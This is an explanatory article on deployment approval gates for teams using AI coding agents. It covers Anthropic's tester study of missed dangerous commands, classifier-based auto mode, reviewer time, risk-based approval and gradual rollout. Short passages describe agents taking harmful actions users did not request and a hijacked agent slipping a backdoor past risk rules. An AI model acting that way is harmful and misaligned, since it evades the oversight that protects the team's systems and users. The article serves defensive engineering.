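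Measuring reviewers' attention requires a test with commands known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

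Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and might have been more careful with their own production database. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This difference also favors auto mode, but it is weaker evidence because users had chosen their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

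A release approval is less tedious than a stream of prompts, comes at a natural pause, and lets the reviewer see a summary of the whole change. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they engage more when judging a whole proposal, although many of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than danger. Having fewer requests to review probably helps too, but even early in a session the testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

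A team can check its approval gate by comparing the releases a reviewer rejects with the approved releases that later fail. If the reviewer rejects one release in 100, and ten of the 99 approved releases later need a fix or a rollback, the reviewer has caught at most one of eleven bad releases. Some of those ten may have looked fine to any reviewer because the fault appeared only under live traffic. A drill is a cleaner test. The team occasionally submits a release with a planted fault, using a job that has no real production credential, and sees whether the reviewer rejects it.

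### How much time the reviews take

The daily review time for a gate is the number of deployments it covers multiplied by the minutes each review takes. The table uses ten minutes for an ordinary release. For a gate that covers only risky changes, it uses one deployment in ten and 20 minutes per review. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Deployments a day | One gate for everything | Gate for risky changes only |
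|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 200 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |

A team that deploys five times a day has time to review every deployment. At 40 a day, reviewing them all at a single approval gate takes most of one person's working day. If the reviewer has only an hour, each deployment gets 90 seconds. If agents then double the number of deployments, each gets 45 seconds, even if nobody decides to review less carefully.

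Coelho's newsletter quotes Anthropic as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reviews would occupy 625 people for eight hours a day. Even the gate for risky changes would need 125 people. A company can bundle many merges into one deployment, which reduces the number of approvals but not the amount of code to read. Bundling also makes it harder to find which change caused a failure.

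Reviewing only risky changes saves time, but it is worthwhile only if it catches enough bad ones. Its catch rate is the share of bad changes that the rules flag as risky, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer spots. Suppose a hurried reviewer who checks every release spots 15% of the bad ones. If the rules flagged 70% of bad changes and the reviewer spotted 40% of those, the team would catch 28%. If the rules flagged only 30%, the team would catch 12%, and reviewing every release would be better. No study in this field provides real values for these rates, so a team has to estimate them from its own failures.

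### Approving everything, approving by risk, or relying on rollback

Requiring approval for every release works best when releases are rare and hard to take back, as they are for an npm package. An unexpected request stands out when the team ships twice a month. But if the reviewer gets 40 requests a day, an intruder's request looks like the rest, and the reviewer may approve it out of habit and hand over the credential.

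If approval slows work too much, people may also bypass it. *Why Change Management Matters to Market Stability*, from DTCC, the company that settles most US securities trades, warns that giving every change the same scrutiny creates bottlenecks and can push work outside formal controls. In the example team, a developer might keep an old cloud key for quick fixes.

Approval by risk saves the reviewer's attention for changes that could do the most harm. DORA recommends flagging these early and scrutinizing them more closely. The example team could flag database migrations, infrastructure plans that delete something, new dependencies, workflow files and any code that handles logins or payments. A fixed script should apply these rules, because an agent that misjudges a change may also misjudge its risk.

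Rules that require approval only for risky changes are better at catching mistakes than attacks. A hijacked agent can put its backdoor in a file that the rules treat as harmless. The two changes that triggered TanStack's malicious releases were themselves harmless, so a gate that judged risk from the code changes would have let both runs through. These rules also let some releases reach production without a person's approval, and the jobs that deploy them hold working credentials. The team can limit the damage by giving routine releases a separate cloud role that can update the service but can't access the database or infrastructure.

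The third policy requires no human approval at release time and relies on tests, gradual rollout and fast rollback. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that when AI more than doubled Spotify's monthly merged changes, the company strengthened its testing and rollback capacity and changed its monitoring, among other things.

In a gradual rollout, a small share of users gets the new build first. Suppose the example service takes 10,000 orders an hour and a new build breaks the checkout page for everyone who gets it. If the build goes to 1% of users for 15 minutes, about 25 orders fail instead of 2,500. The error rate among those users clearly shows a fault that a reviewer might have missed when reading the code.

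A rarer fault, affecting one order in 1,000, has about a 2.5% chance of appearing among those 25 orders. Gradual rollout also does little against a backdoor, which causes no errors, or against a migration that deletes data from a database all users share. Rollback can't undo the leak of a secret.

The example team doesn't have to choose one policy for everything:

| Change | Suggested policy | Reason |
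|---|---|---|
| New version of the npm package | A person approves each one | Releases are infrequent, and users keep the copies they install |
| Database migration or infrastructure deletion | A person approves each one and reads the plan | Returning to the old build may not restore the data |
| Login, payment or workflow code, or a new dependency | A person approves it after a colleague's review | A fault may cause no visible errors |
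| Other changes to the web service | A colleague's review, tests and gradual rollout | The team can detect most faults and undo them quickly |

In the last row, a person still reviews the change, but before the merge, when the change is small and its author can explain it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, almost a third of pull requests no longer got a human review before merging. If a team in the same position also dropped the production gate, it would remove the only human check on its routine releases. It should decide beforehand which changes may go out unread.
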